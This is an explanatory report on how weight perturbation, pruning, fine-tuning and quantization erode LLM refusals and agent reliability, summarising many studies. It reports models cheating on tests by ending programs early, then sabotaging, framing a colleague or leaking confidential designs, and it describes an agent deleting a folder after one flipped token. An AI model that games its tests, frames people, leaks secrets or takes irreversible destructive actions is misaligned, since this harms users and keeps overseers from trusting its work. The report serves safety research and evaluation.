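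Random sampling and differences in context can change a model's behaviour in ways that look like the effect of a change to its weights. To isolate the effect of the weights, an experimenter gives the old and new versions the same context. The experimenter then either has both versions always pick the most probable token, or samples many outputs from each and compares how often they are unsafe.

### Estimating the effect of a change

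Let θ stand for all the weights and S(θ) for a safety score, such as the average probability that the model responds safely to a harmful request. For a small change Δθ, the first-order estimate of the change in the score is

ΔS ≈ ∇S · Δθ = Σ (∂S/∂θᵢ) Δθᵢ

The gradient ∇S lists how fast S changes with each weight. For example, if S falls by 0.5 per unit increase in one weight, raising that weight by 0.01 lowers S by about 0.005. The estimate is the sum of these effects over all the weights.

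The direction of a change can therefore matter far more than its size. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights, S is equally sensitive to all of them, and each one changes by the same tiny amount. If the weights go up or down at random, most of the effects on S cancel, and the total is typically about 89,000 (the square root of 8 billion) times the effect of one weight. If every change lowers S, the total is 8 billion times that effect.

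The estimate fails for larger changes because the gradient changes as the weights change. It also fails where the gradient is zero, since it predicts no effect in any direction. Adding a curvature term, ½ΔθᵀHΔθ, helps in both cases. H is a table of how fast each part of the gradient changes with each weight.

Curvature does not help if S jumps. When the software always picks the most probable token, a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the output identical. But if the change makes a different token the most probable, the rest of the response can change too. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that as the weights were disturbed more, pass-or-fail scores stayed constant and then collapsed, while scores based on token probabilities changed smoothly.

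### When a small shift flips a choice

Suppose the agent on the office server can either delete exports_old or compare it with the current folder. The model gives each possible next token a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. The margin is the top token's score minus its rival's.

Suppose comparing has a higher score than deleting, and a change to the weights raises the score for deleting by 0.2 relative to the score for comparing. If comparing was ahead by 0.1, deleting is now ahead by 0.1, but if comparing was ahead by 4, it is still ahead by 3.8. Raising both scores by 0.2 would leave the margin unchanged.

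If the software samples instead, and these are the only two candidates, the probability of deleting is 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the margin. With the narrow margin, the probability rises from 47.5% to 52.5%, a much smaller effect than a complete reversal. With the wide margin, it rises from 1.8% to 2.2%, a small increase that still adds about 4,000 deletions per million such choices.

According to *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), a model's top-scoring token changes exactly when another token's score rises relative to it by more than the gap between the two. Measurements in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) fit this. A small model processed the same text twice, once alone and once in a batch with other requests, which slightly changes how the computer rounds its calculations. The top token changed in 62 of 32,640 choices (0.19%), and all 62 were among the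 4.3% of choices where the top two scores were closest. The weights stayed the same in this experiment, but a given shift in the scores has the same effect whether it comes from rounding or from a change to the weights.

At that rate, a 1,000-token output would have about an 85% chance of at least one flip, if flips were independent. Most flips would be harmless, such as one synonym replacing another.

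### From one token to a different tool call

A flip does more damage at the start of a command. Suppose the model has written the opening of a tool call, and the next token will be either "diff", which compares files, or "rm", which deletes them. After "diff", the model will probably name two folders, and the comparison will show that exports_old contains records that exist nowhere else. After "rm", the model will probably name one folder, and the program will delete it.

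One flipped token is enough to cause the deletion, because every later token depends on it. The program would accept the call, since both commands are valid. This example is invented, and the rounding experiment did not look at tool calls, so neither shows how often a flipped token leads to a harmful action.

### Early evidence from 2024

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for parts of two Llama 2 chat models that matter for refusals but not for ordinary tasks. They used pruning, which sets chosen weights to zero, and low-rank changes, which remove simple patterns across a whole table of weights. Removing about 3% of the weights, or 2.5% of the patterns, raised the share of harmful prompts that the models answered from zero to over 90%. The models kept most of their ordinary abilities.

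Small random changes, by contrast, did not stop models from refusing harmful requests in a study by Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They changed all the weights of four open models in random directions, increased the size of the change in steps, and tested each version on 80 harmful prompts. Once the changes passed a certain size, safety dropped abruptly, whereas performance on ordinary tasks declined gradually. The researchers called the region in which the models kept refusing the "safety basin".

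The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it contained certain phrases. This test is crude because it would count gibberish without those phrases as harmful. However, they report that the models still wrote fluently after their safety had collapsed, so gibberish is probably not the main explanation for the collapse. Small disturbances to the weights also made some jailbreaks less effective, probably because the attackers had tailored those jailbreaks to the exact original weights.

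The two results are compatible because the effects of random changes to the weights largely cancel out, while the effects of deliberately chosen changes can add up. Chen and colleagues later tested both kinds. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that, at a given noise level, more than 90% of random directions of change left the safety score unchanged. Even a small change in the worst direction they could find destroyed the model's abilities.

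The basin therefore doesn't guarantee that every change below a certain size is harmless. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) infers from the basin's sharp edge that one large training step is especially dangerous, while many small ones might stay inside. But small steps in the same direction can also add up and cross the edge.

### How few weights can matter?

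Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, turned the first-order estimate into a measure of each weight's importance, called Expected Safety Impact. It combines how sensitive the safety score is to a weight with an estimate of how much that weight is likely to vary. To test the measure, they added random noise to the 1% of weights it ranked highest and, for comparison, to a random 1%. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model then answered.

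| Model | Unchanged | Random 1% disturbed | Highest-ranked 1% disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15.3% | 15.6% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 16.2% | 16.9% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 3.2% | 3.5% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B (base model) | 55.1% | 55.1% | 78.5% |

This is stronger evidence than the pruning study's main figure because the random comparison rules out the possibility that disturbing any 1% of the weights would have the same effect. Earlier ways of ranking weights raised the rate for Llama 3 8B to 37.6% at most. These figures measure only harmful answers, so they don't show how useful each model remained.

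Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, changed 0.19% of the weights in Llama 2 7B Chat. The model then answered 53% of harmful prompts without a standard refusal phrase. Its accuracy on a short test of general ability fell from 52.2% to 51.6%.

That tiny share of the model is still about 13 million weights, which the researchers chose for their importance to refusals, so the result doesn't show that a few random faults would have the same effect. The study didn't compare these weights with random ones, the model dates from 2023, and the changes were simulated. Neither this study nor the one on Expected Safety Impact tested an agent. A weight change could be worse for an agent than for a chatbot, because it affects every later step without anyone repeating an attack.

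### When refusal depends on the first few tokens

One reason for this fragility may be that safety training mostly changes how a response begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, called this shallow safety alignment. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

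The researchers then took the base version of the model, which had no safety training, and started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model could evidently continue a refusal, and mainly lacked the tendency to start one. The safety-trained models also often continued a harmful answer when given its opening, and their rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening got longer.

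The researchers also compared the token probabilities of trained and base models at each position in a harmful answer, and found the largest differences in the first few tokens. A weight change may therefore need to change only a few early tokens to turn a refusal into compliance, which also helps explain why brief further training can undo refusals.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on how training works. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, the training signal on that token's score has size 1 − p. If the opening word of a refusal has a probability of 0.05, it gets a signal of 0.95, while a later word with a probability of 0.99 gets a signal of 0.01. The base model can already predict the rest of a refusal once it has begun, so training has little to correct there.

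Their proof assumes that later tokens have a probability close to 1. In the two Llama models they measured, the probabilities of later tokens did rise sharply, but the researchers consider values around 0.5 high because a refusal can continue in many equivalent ways. A probability of 0.5 would only halve the training signal, so the explanation is plausible but probably incomplete.

It is less clear how shallow the newest models' alignment is. *ShallowDefend* (2026) calls current models' alignment shallow, but cites research from 2024 for this. Training can also have deeper effects. In *SAVeR²* (2026), training models to reason about safety changed their predictions throughout the response to safety-related prompts, but changed them very little on general prompts.

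The internal state of a model with shallow safety training may still show that a response is harmful, even late in the response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harm in a model's internal state become clearer as a harmful response continues, if researchers read them at the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. But these signs do not reliably affect the output, as with the models that recognised a harmful request and called the tool anyway.

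### Is safety in a separate part of the model?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found evidence against the idea that developers could preserve a model's refusals by protecting a small set of weights and letting the rest change. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, they studied five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. They looked for a safety subspace, meaning a limited set of directions in which changes to the weights affect safety but not usefulness.

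Researchers started from the main directions in which safety training had moved models' weights. They then trained the models further, on either mathematics or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each change that lay along those directions. Compared with keeping the part along random directions, this improved accuracy more after the mathematics training and made the models more harmful after the harmful training. These directions seem to strongly affect behaviour in general rather than safety in particular.

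Next, they trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the change in the weights that lay along the same directions. The models became less harmful but also worse at mathematics. If safety had its own subspace, this should have removed the harm with little loss of accuracy.

This is consistent with the finding that disturbing 1% of the weights can break refusals, because a small part of a model can be necessary for refusal without containing everything refusal depends on. For example, refusing a request to commit fraud depends on interpreting the request, and the model uses the same ability for ordinary work. The pruning study also found that freezing the safety-critical weights gave little protection against deliberate retraining, perhaps because changes to the other weights bypassed the frozen ones.

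Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, suggest that the answer depends partly on how the weights are described. They froze the most safety-relevant weights of a Llama 2 model, then trained the rest on another task. With nothing frozen, the model gave harmful responses to 54% of the test attacks. Freezing 10% of the weights reduced this to 34%, and freezing 50% reduced it to 18%. When the researchers described the same weights in a different coordinate system, in which each coordinate combines many weights, freezing 10% of the coordinates reduced the rate to 15%. Safety was spread across many individual weights but concentrated in fewer of the new coordinates, which makes it easier to protect, though it is still not fully separate from the model's other abilities.

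### Can training make safety less sensitive?

Developers can also train a model so that it stays safe when its weights change slightly, instead of protecting particular weights. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with a short extra stage after ordinary safety training. The method makes a small random change to the weights and then the opposite change, compares the safety scores of the two results, and moves the weights towards the better one.

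The table gives the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B answered under different disturbances.

| Disturbance | Original model | After more ordinary safety training | After the extra stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Strong random noise in the weights | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% |

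Most of the improvement came from the ordinary training. With 4-bit weights, the extra stage made no difference on this measure, although two other ways of scoring the same responses showed small gains. The stage added about 13% to the training time and worked better than the same number of extra steps of ordinary training. It is a reasonable addition to good safety training but does not replace it.

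Random disturbances are also the easier case. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, train against the worst change of length ρ within a safety-critical part of the model. They approximate the worst resulting loss (the error that training reduces) as

L + ρ‖g‖ + ½ρ²λ

where L is the current loss, g is its gradient and λ is the greatest curvature in any direction, all within that part of the model. Lowering λ allows a larger change before the loss reaches a dangerous level. By their formula, the permitted distance is proportional to 1/√λ. Their method reduced λ from 9.5, under the best earlier method, to 6.2, which would extend that distance by about 23% if nothing else changed.

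Tested separately, this component gave only a small practical gain. It reduced unsafe responses from 28.8% to 26.3% on unfamiliar types of harmful prompt, but slightly increased them on familiar types, from 26.6% to 27.3%. The main experiments varied the prompts and the quality of the training data rather than the weights, so they don't show that the model would withstand a change to its weights.

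Chen and colleagues derived a guaranteed minimum safety score that holds for any change of a given size, including a malicious one. It applies to a version of the model with random noise added to its weights. Qwen2.5-7B kept a safety score of at least 90% with noise of about 0.003 per weight. But the guaranteed score falls to 50% once the total length of a further change reaches about 0.004. Spread evenly over 7 billion weights, that is less than a ten-millionth per weight, tens of thousands of times smaller than the noise the model tolerated. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee is loose. They also found that adding noise during pre-training makes a model more tolerant of later changes, but they tested this only on a 127-million-parameter version of GPT-2, far smaller than the models that run today's agents.

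## What does fine-tuning do to an agent's safety?

Companies often fine-tune a model on examples of the kind of work they do, which usually contain nothing harmful. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) tested how such training affects safety. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmless web tasks, its success rate on a separate set of harmless web tasks rose from 2.4% to 22.4%, and the share of harmful web tasks it completed rose from 23.8% to 61.9%.

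The harmful tasks took place on seven mock websites and included buying illegal goods and uploading private medical data. The researchers also trained models to write and run code, then asked them to do harmful things, such as delete the file that lists a computer's user accounts. Two of the coding models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are closed, meaning their weights are not public. The table shows rates before and after training.

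| Model and training | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

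### Weaker refusals or better skills?

A model can complete more harmful tasks because it refuses fewer of them or because it fails at fewer of them. After fine-tuning, Llama completed 24 more of the 63 harmful web tasks, because it refused 15 fewer and failed at nine fewer. Qwen refused six more and still completed 27 more, so its entire increase came from greater skill. Hahm and colleagues describe fine-tuning as weakening refusals, which fits Llama and Gemini much better than Qwen or GPT-4o-mini. More refusal training would address only the loss of refusals, not the gain in skill.

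Giving an agent written procedures for harmless tasks can make it less safe without changing its weights. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), agents given such procedures got better at those tasks but also took more unsafe actions when a request was harmful.

Fine-tuning does not always make an agent much less safe. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) used 144 simulated tool tasks. The researchers expected training for helpfulness to degrade safety dramatically, but it did not. However, the models had scored poorly on safety to begin with, so their scores had less room to fall.

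### Why not start every reply with "I can't"?

Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals on the mock websites began with "I cannot". Afterwards, the most likely first tokens were ones that start an action. Since safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, Hahm and colleagues tried inserting "I can't" at the start of every reply and letting the model continue.

Llama then completed none of the harmful web tasks, down from 76.2% (a higher starting rate than in the main experiment). But its success on harmless tasks also fell, from 22.4% to 10.3% on the web and from 84.3% to 46.8% in coding, because the most likely continuation of "I can't" is a refusal, whatever the user asked for. The prefix was less effective against harmful coding tasks, where the completion rate fell only from 63.4% to 48.1%.

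Their remedy, Prefix INjection Guard (PING), searches for an opening that leads to refusals only when the request is harmful. GPT-4o proposes five openings in each of 20 rounds. A program tries each one on a small set of tasks and calculates

share of harmless tasks completed + share of harmful tasks refused

Each round builds on the best openings from the previous one, and the opening with the highest total score is chosen. The opening "I can't" scores well on the second term of that total but badly on the first.

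PING raised refusals of harmful tasks by an average of 68.3 percentage points for web agents and 44.6 for coding agents, while success on harmless tasks fell by only 1.8 points. Even with PING, the Llama coding agent refused only 35.6% of harmful tasks and the Gemini agent 69.5%. Adding a separate safety classifier raised the Gemini agent's refusal rate to 80.8%.

A short opening can work because fine-tuning seems to leave the model's internal recognition of harm largely intact. In the fine-tuned Llama, phrases such as "hacking tools" still produced a strong harm signal, and shifting the activations in the direction of that signal raised refusals on the web tasks from zero to 95.9%. *DataShield* (2026) found that harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separable inside a model after harmless fine-tuning, even though the model became more inclined to comply.

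### Removing the harmful steps from training data

A developer can also have one model write the trajectories that train another. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, tested whether deleting harmful steps makes such data safe. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 trajectories in which an agent does an ordinary job but takes some harmful steps. In one, an agent analysing students' answers slows down an unrelated program that monitors the campus printers.

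Gemini then removed the harmful steps to produce a second set, and wrote harmless trajectories from scratch for a third. Dixit trained a copy of Llama 3.3 70B on each set and ran each copy 1,000 times in the *Agentic Misalignment* scenario where the model can leak confidential designs.

| Training data | Runs in which the model leaked |
|---|---|
| No further training | 4.6% |
| Public collection of tool-use examples | 7.3% |
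| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful steps included | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. Dixit infers that the instruction to write harmful trajectories left traces throughout them, perhaps in the choice or order of tools, but the experiment does not identify these traces. Gemini's harmless trajectories alone raised the rate by 10.9 points, so harmful intent explains less than half of the 20.3-point increase.

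Scores on standard tests of toxicity, bias, truthfulness and dangerous knowledge fell by similar amounts for all the trained models, so these tests would not have identified the models that leaked most. The damage was also narrow, as blackmail stayed below 3% and tests for covert scheming found none. All 1,000 runs used the same prompt, so the small error margins don't measure how much the rate would change with different wording.

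### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from weakened refusal, in which the model merely complies with harmful requests it would once have declined.

In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code. As Kaplan recounts in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, for instance that AI should enslave humanity. The same code had little effect when the training examples presented it as educational. So the code alone can't explain the misalignment, and what it implies about the assistant writing it seems to matter. OpenAI found that training on wrong answers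 in any of many narrow fields also led to misaligned answers on unrelated questions, while training on correct answers did not.

One possible explanation is that a broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one. Training a model to give bad medical advice can make harmful answers more likely either in medicine alone or on every topic. Research that Dixit cites found the broad change more efficient and more stable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still treats the cause as an open question.

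Some models resist becoming misaligned through fine-tuning. Kaplan cites a test of nine open models in which training on insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.07% to only 0.68%. Insecure code had relatively little effect on Qwen 2.5 models, but bad medical advice did misalign the 7-billion-parameter version, so a model that resists one dataset may not resist another.

The effect was much larger in Gulati and Raval's *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026). They trained Gemma 3 4B, a small model that accepts images, on photographs of faces paired with racially stereotyped answers. A model judge then scored Gemma's answers to unrelated questions about images from 0 to 100, where higher is worse. The score was 1.4 before training, 39.1 when a tenth of the training data was harmful, and 70.7 when all of it was. The 39.1 figure is uncertain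 because the paper reports the same score and error margin for a different experiment, so one of the two may be a mistake.

On questions without images, the fully harmful version scored only 41.2, so a text-only test would have understated the problem. Retraining on harmless examples reduced the misalignment but did not remove it. The scores are based on the worst of three answers and are not percentages of harmful replies.

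Fine-tuning can also improve behaviour beyond the fields it covers. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and report improvements on dozens of alignment benchmarks, including in fields outside the training.

### When training rewards cheating

A model can also become misaligned by learning to cheat during reinforcement learning. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic that Kaplan summarises, a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then showed misaligned behaviour in six other tests, including sabotage. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made its answers look aligned in chat, but the misalignment persisted when the model worked as an agent, so testing it only in chat would have missed the problem.

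In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the basic effect with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by ending the program before the tests ran. Once the model had learned to cheat, it cheated on nearly every attempt, and its misalignment scores rose on other evaluations. In one of these, a trading assistant can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. Misalignment scores did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

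In another version, the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had not learned to cheat. As with the educational code, the context changed the meaning of the same behaviour. Jose and Stastny suggest that pre-training links cheating with broader misconduct, and that learning to cheat strengthens both.

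They also tried to prevent this link by first training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model then described cheating favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents, with combined scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. So what a model writes about its values can be a poor guide to how further training will affect it.

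Models that learn to cheat do not always become broadly misaligned. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained several open models that reliably learned to cheat but became misaligned only on some tests. One small Olmo model framed the colleague in 65% of runs but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of general questions. In a second training run with a different random start, the rates were 39% and 3.5%. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model they tested, changed very little when its prompt described the cheats.

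### Known doses of bad advice

Kaplan measured how much harmful data it takes to change a model. He used 6,000 medical questions and replaced between 0% and 100% of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones, so every version received the same amount of training. He then used 30 questions, each worded six ways, to test whether the models would turn down resources, access or influence beyond what their task required.

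The baseline was the version trained only on correct answers, because even that training lowered refusals of harmful requests, by 19 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points in Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning switched off.

Every version also answered all the questions twice. The model was unchanged between runs, so any difference between the two sets of answers must be noise. The gap was typically about 3 points. It was statistically significant in two of 40 cases, which is the number expected by chance at the 5% level.

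The table shows how many percentage points the share of aligned answers fell from the reference version. Unlike Llama, Qwen has a mode in which it reasons before answering.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | Not tested |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | Not tested |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
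| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

Training changed the 75% version of the model, but reasoning kept most of the change out of its answers. With reasoning on, it was indistinguishable from the reference. With reasoning off, its rate of aligned answers was 30 points lower. On a measure of power-seeking, its activations had also moved 71% of the way towards those of the fully harmful version.

At the 75% dose, a few sentences of reasoning, capped at 256 tokens, removed about four fifths of the shift, even though the cap usually cut the reasoning off partway. Fewer than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer, so the model was not planning something harmful and then writing an acceptable answer. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots also seemed to remove part of the shift, though this result is less certain.

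Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also give the original safety training more influence over the answer. Training on examples that include reasoning would test the first explanation. If it is correct, the shift should then appear with reasoning on as well.

The result matters in practice because operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. But Kaplan tested chat answers rather than tool calls, on two models with at most 9 billion parameters, and few companies would knowingly train on data that is 75% harmful. He leaves open whether reasoning hides the change as completely in larger models.

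### Testing a model after an update

A company that updates its agent can give the old and new versions the same test requests and count how many outcomes change. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define this share as

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

where gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t produces for request x, such as answering, refusing, asking a person or taking an action. Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, the new version carries out 40 that the old one refused and refuses 20 that the old one carried out. D is then 6%, although the overall refusal rate has fallen by only two percentage points. The 40 new actions are the ones to inspect first.

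D needs a null test of its own. If a model refuses a request with probability p, two independent runs of the same version will disagree with probability

2p(1 − p)

For p = 0.9, this is 18%, so a D of 18% on such requests could mean that nothing has changed. If the update lowers the probability of refusal to 0.8, the expected D rises to 26%. But if the old version refused exactly half the time, the expected D is 50% whatever the new version does. The company should therefore run the old version twice to measure the noise, and compare the two versions' refusal rates.

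The statistic also doesn't measure changes within a type of outcome. If the old agent compared exports_old with the current folder and the new agent deletes exports_old, both count as taking an action. Separate categories for reading, reversible changes and irreversible changes would distinguish them.

Detecting a small change in rare behaviour requires a large test. Kaplan calculates that reliably distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. Detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many questions. Different wordings of one question do not count as independent.

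The company should test the agent in the settings where it will run, including tasks with real tool calls as well as chat. It should test a reasoning model with reasoning both on and off. To find out whether particular training data caused a change, the company also needs to test a second version trained on the same amount of harmless data.

Customers who use a model through its developer's service may not know when it changes. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests. Customers should therefore retest the model on a schedule, even if the developer has not announced an update.

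## What do compression and memory faults do to agents?

Quantization and memory faults change a model's weights as a side effect, unlike fine-tuning, which changes them on purpose. Operators quantize a model to save memory, which changes nearly every weight a little. A memory fault happens when a chip fails, and it may change a single weight enormously.

### Rounding to 4 bits

Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.7 and 0.7. Four bits can represent 16 values, and a simple scheme uses 15 of them for the multiples of 0.1 in that range. Each weight is rounded to the nearest multiple, so 0.234 becomes 0.2, 0.04 becomes zero, and no weight changes by more than 0.05. With 8 bits, the values are only about 0.0055 apart, so 0.234 becomes roughly 0.2315.

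One large weight makes the rounding coarser for every weight that shares its step size. If the largest weight were 2.8, the 4-bit values would be 0.4 apart and 0.234 would round to 0.4. Quantization software therefore divides the weights into small groups, often of 32 or 128, and gives each group its own step size.

### More calls to tools the agent does not have

Developers often describe 4-bit quantization as nearly lossless because it lowers a model's scores on standard tests by only a point or two. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether this holds for agents handling simulated customer service for a shop and a phone company. It tested four models in both settings and two more in the phone setting only, for ten combinations of model and setting, each with 456 runs at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

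No change in final score was statistically significant at 4 bits. But for the Gemma 4 31B agent at the phone company, calls to tools it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3% of all tool calls.

Nearly all of the missing tools were real ones on the customer's phone, such as a check of whether the phone can send picture messages. The agent was supposed to ask the customer to run them. The 16-bit version made the same mistake with the same tools, but less often. Of the 1,646 such calls at 4 bits, only three were to tools that the 16-bit version had never wrongly called.

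In one run, the 4-bit agent worked out that the phone was stuck on a slow network and had the customer change the setting. But it also called two of the customer's tools itself, the picture-message check four times and another tool six times, and got an error each time. The tenth error ended the run, which scored zero. The 16-bit agent made the same diagnosis, asked the customer to run the checks and solved the problem.

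The 38.3% is based on calls rather than separate mistakes, so an agent that repeats one bad call ten times adds ten to the total. Some of the increase may come from agents repeating the same bad call more times. The number of runs with five or more failed calls rose from 51 to 173.

These calls did no damage because the program had no such tool to run. If the agent had been able to operate the customer's phone and had only been told not to, the same calls would have run.

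### How an allowance of ten errors hid the problem

The benchmark ends a run after ten failed calls. The Gemma agent completed 55% of the runs in which at least one call failed, at both 16 bits and 4 bits. The 4-bit version made more failed calls per run (3.64, compared with 1.45 at 16 bits), but it usually had enough attempts left to finish.

To see what a stricter limit would do, Jang and colleagues recalculated the score as

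S(K) = share of runs that succeed with at most K failed calls

K is the maximum number of failed calls a run can include and still count as a success. A run that succeeds after three failed calls therefore counts as a success when K is 10 but as a failure when K is 2. The 4-bit agent scored 1.3 points below the 16-bit agent when K was 10, 7.5 points below when K was 5, and 16.7 points below when K was 2. Lowering K from 10 to 2 reduced the 16-bit agent's score by about 10 points and the 4-bit agent's by about 25, because more of the 4-bit agent's successes had come after several failed calls.

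At 4 bits, the agent used up even the allowance of ten more often, in 46 runs instead of 5. All 46 scored zero, yet the overall score barely fell, so the agent would probably have failed many of those tasks anyway.

The researchers calculated these scores from finished runs and did not rerun the agents under the stricter limits. This matters little if the agent doesn't know its limit, because it would behave the same way until the run was cut off. It matters more that real systems vary in how many errors they allow. For example, an agent can repeat a failed search but can't undo a payment to the wrong account.

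### Why most combinations showed no significant damage

The rate of failed calls rose significantly in only two of the ten combinations, both at the phone company.

| Model at the phone company | Final score, 16 bits → 4 bits | Calls to tools it did not have, 16 bits → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.7% → 65.4% | 19.5% → 38.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 54.2% → 50.7% | 19.3% → 23.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 98.2% → 96.3% | 0.3% → 1.2% |
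| Qwen3.5 9B | 91.6% → 95.2% | 0.6% → 0.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 96.3% → 96.9% | 0.4% → 0.5% |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 98.2% → 96.3% | 0.0% → 0.3% |

The rise for Qwen3.5 27B was statistically significant but too small to matter much. In the shop, the customer had no tools for the agent to confuse with its own. Failures there mostly involved records the agent could not find, and these failures did not rise significantly for any model.

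Jang and colleagues explain the pattern by the margin between the best and second-best token, since rounding mostly reverses close choices. A model that almost never calls the wrong tool at 16 bits probably has few close choices. This fits the Qwen models and explains why quantization caused so few new kinds of error. But the two Gemma models made the mistake about equally often at 16 bits, and only one got much worse after quantization. A low error rate before quantization is therefore reassuring, but a high one does not show how much worse the model will get. The researchers could not measure the margins directly because they had no token probabilities.

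At 8 bits, no combination had a significantly lower score or a significantly higher rate of failed calls. An operator with the extra memory to run a model at 8 bits could avoid the problem.

### Does compression weaken refusals?

An agent that calls a missing tool is unreliable, but it has not agreed to do anything harmful. Quantization could also make a model more willing to follow harmful requests, but the evidence on this is mixed.

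Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, gave 313 harmful prompts to six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. None of the models gave harmful answers more often when compressed from 16 bits to 4. For Qwen3 8B, the rate was 6.7% at 16 bits and 5.4% at 4 bits. In three Qwen3 models, however, words associated with compliance were somewhat more prominent at 4 bits in the internal states just before the model answered a harmful prompt. The researchers treat this shift as an early warning, but they measured it with a hand-made word list, and it had no visible effect on the answers.

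By contrast, 4-bit weights roughly doubled the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B answered in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

The largest losses of safety come from methods that train the model further while compressing it. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three such methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, which originally answered 0.3% of harmful requests. The table shows the rate after each method.

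| Method | Ten harmless examples, 4 bits | Ten harmless examples, 8 bits | Ten openly harmful examples, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 15.1% | 71.2% |
| AQLM | 18.5% | 17.1% | 77.4% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 41.7% | 85.3% |

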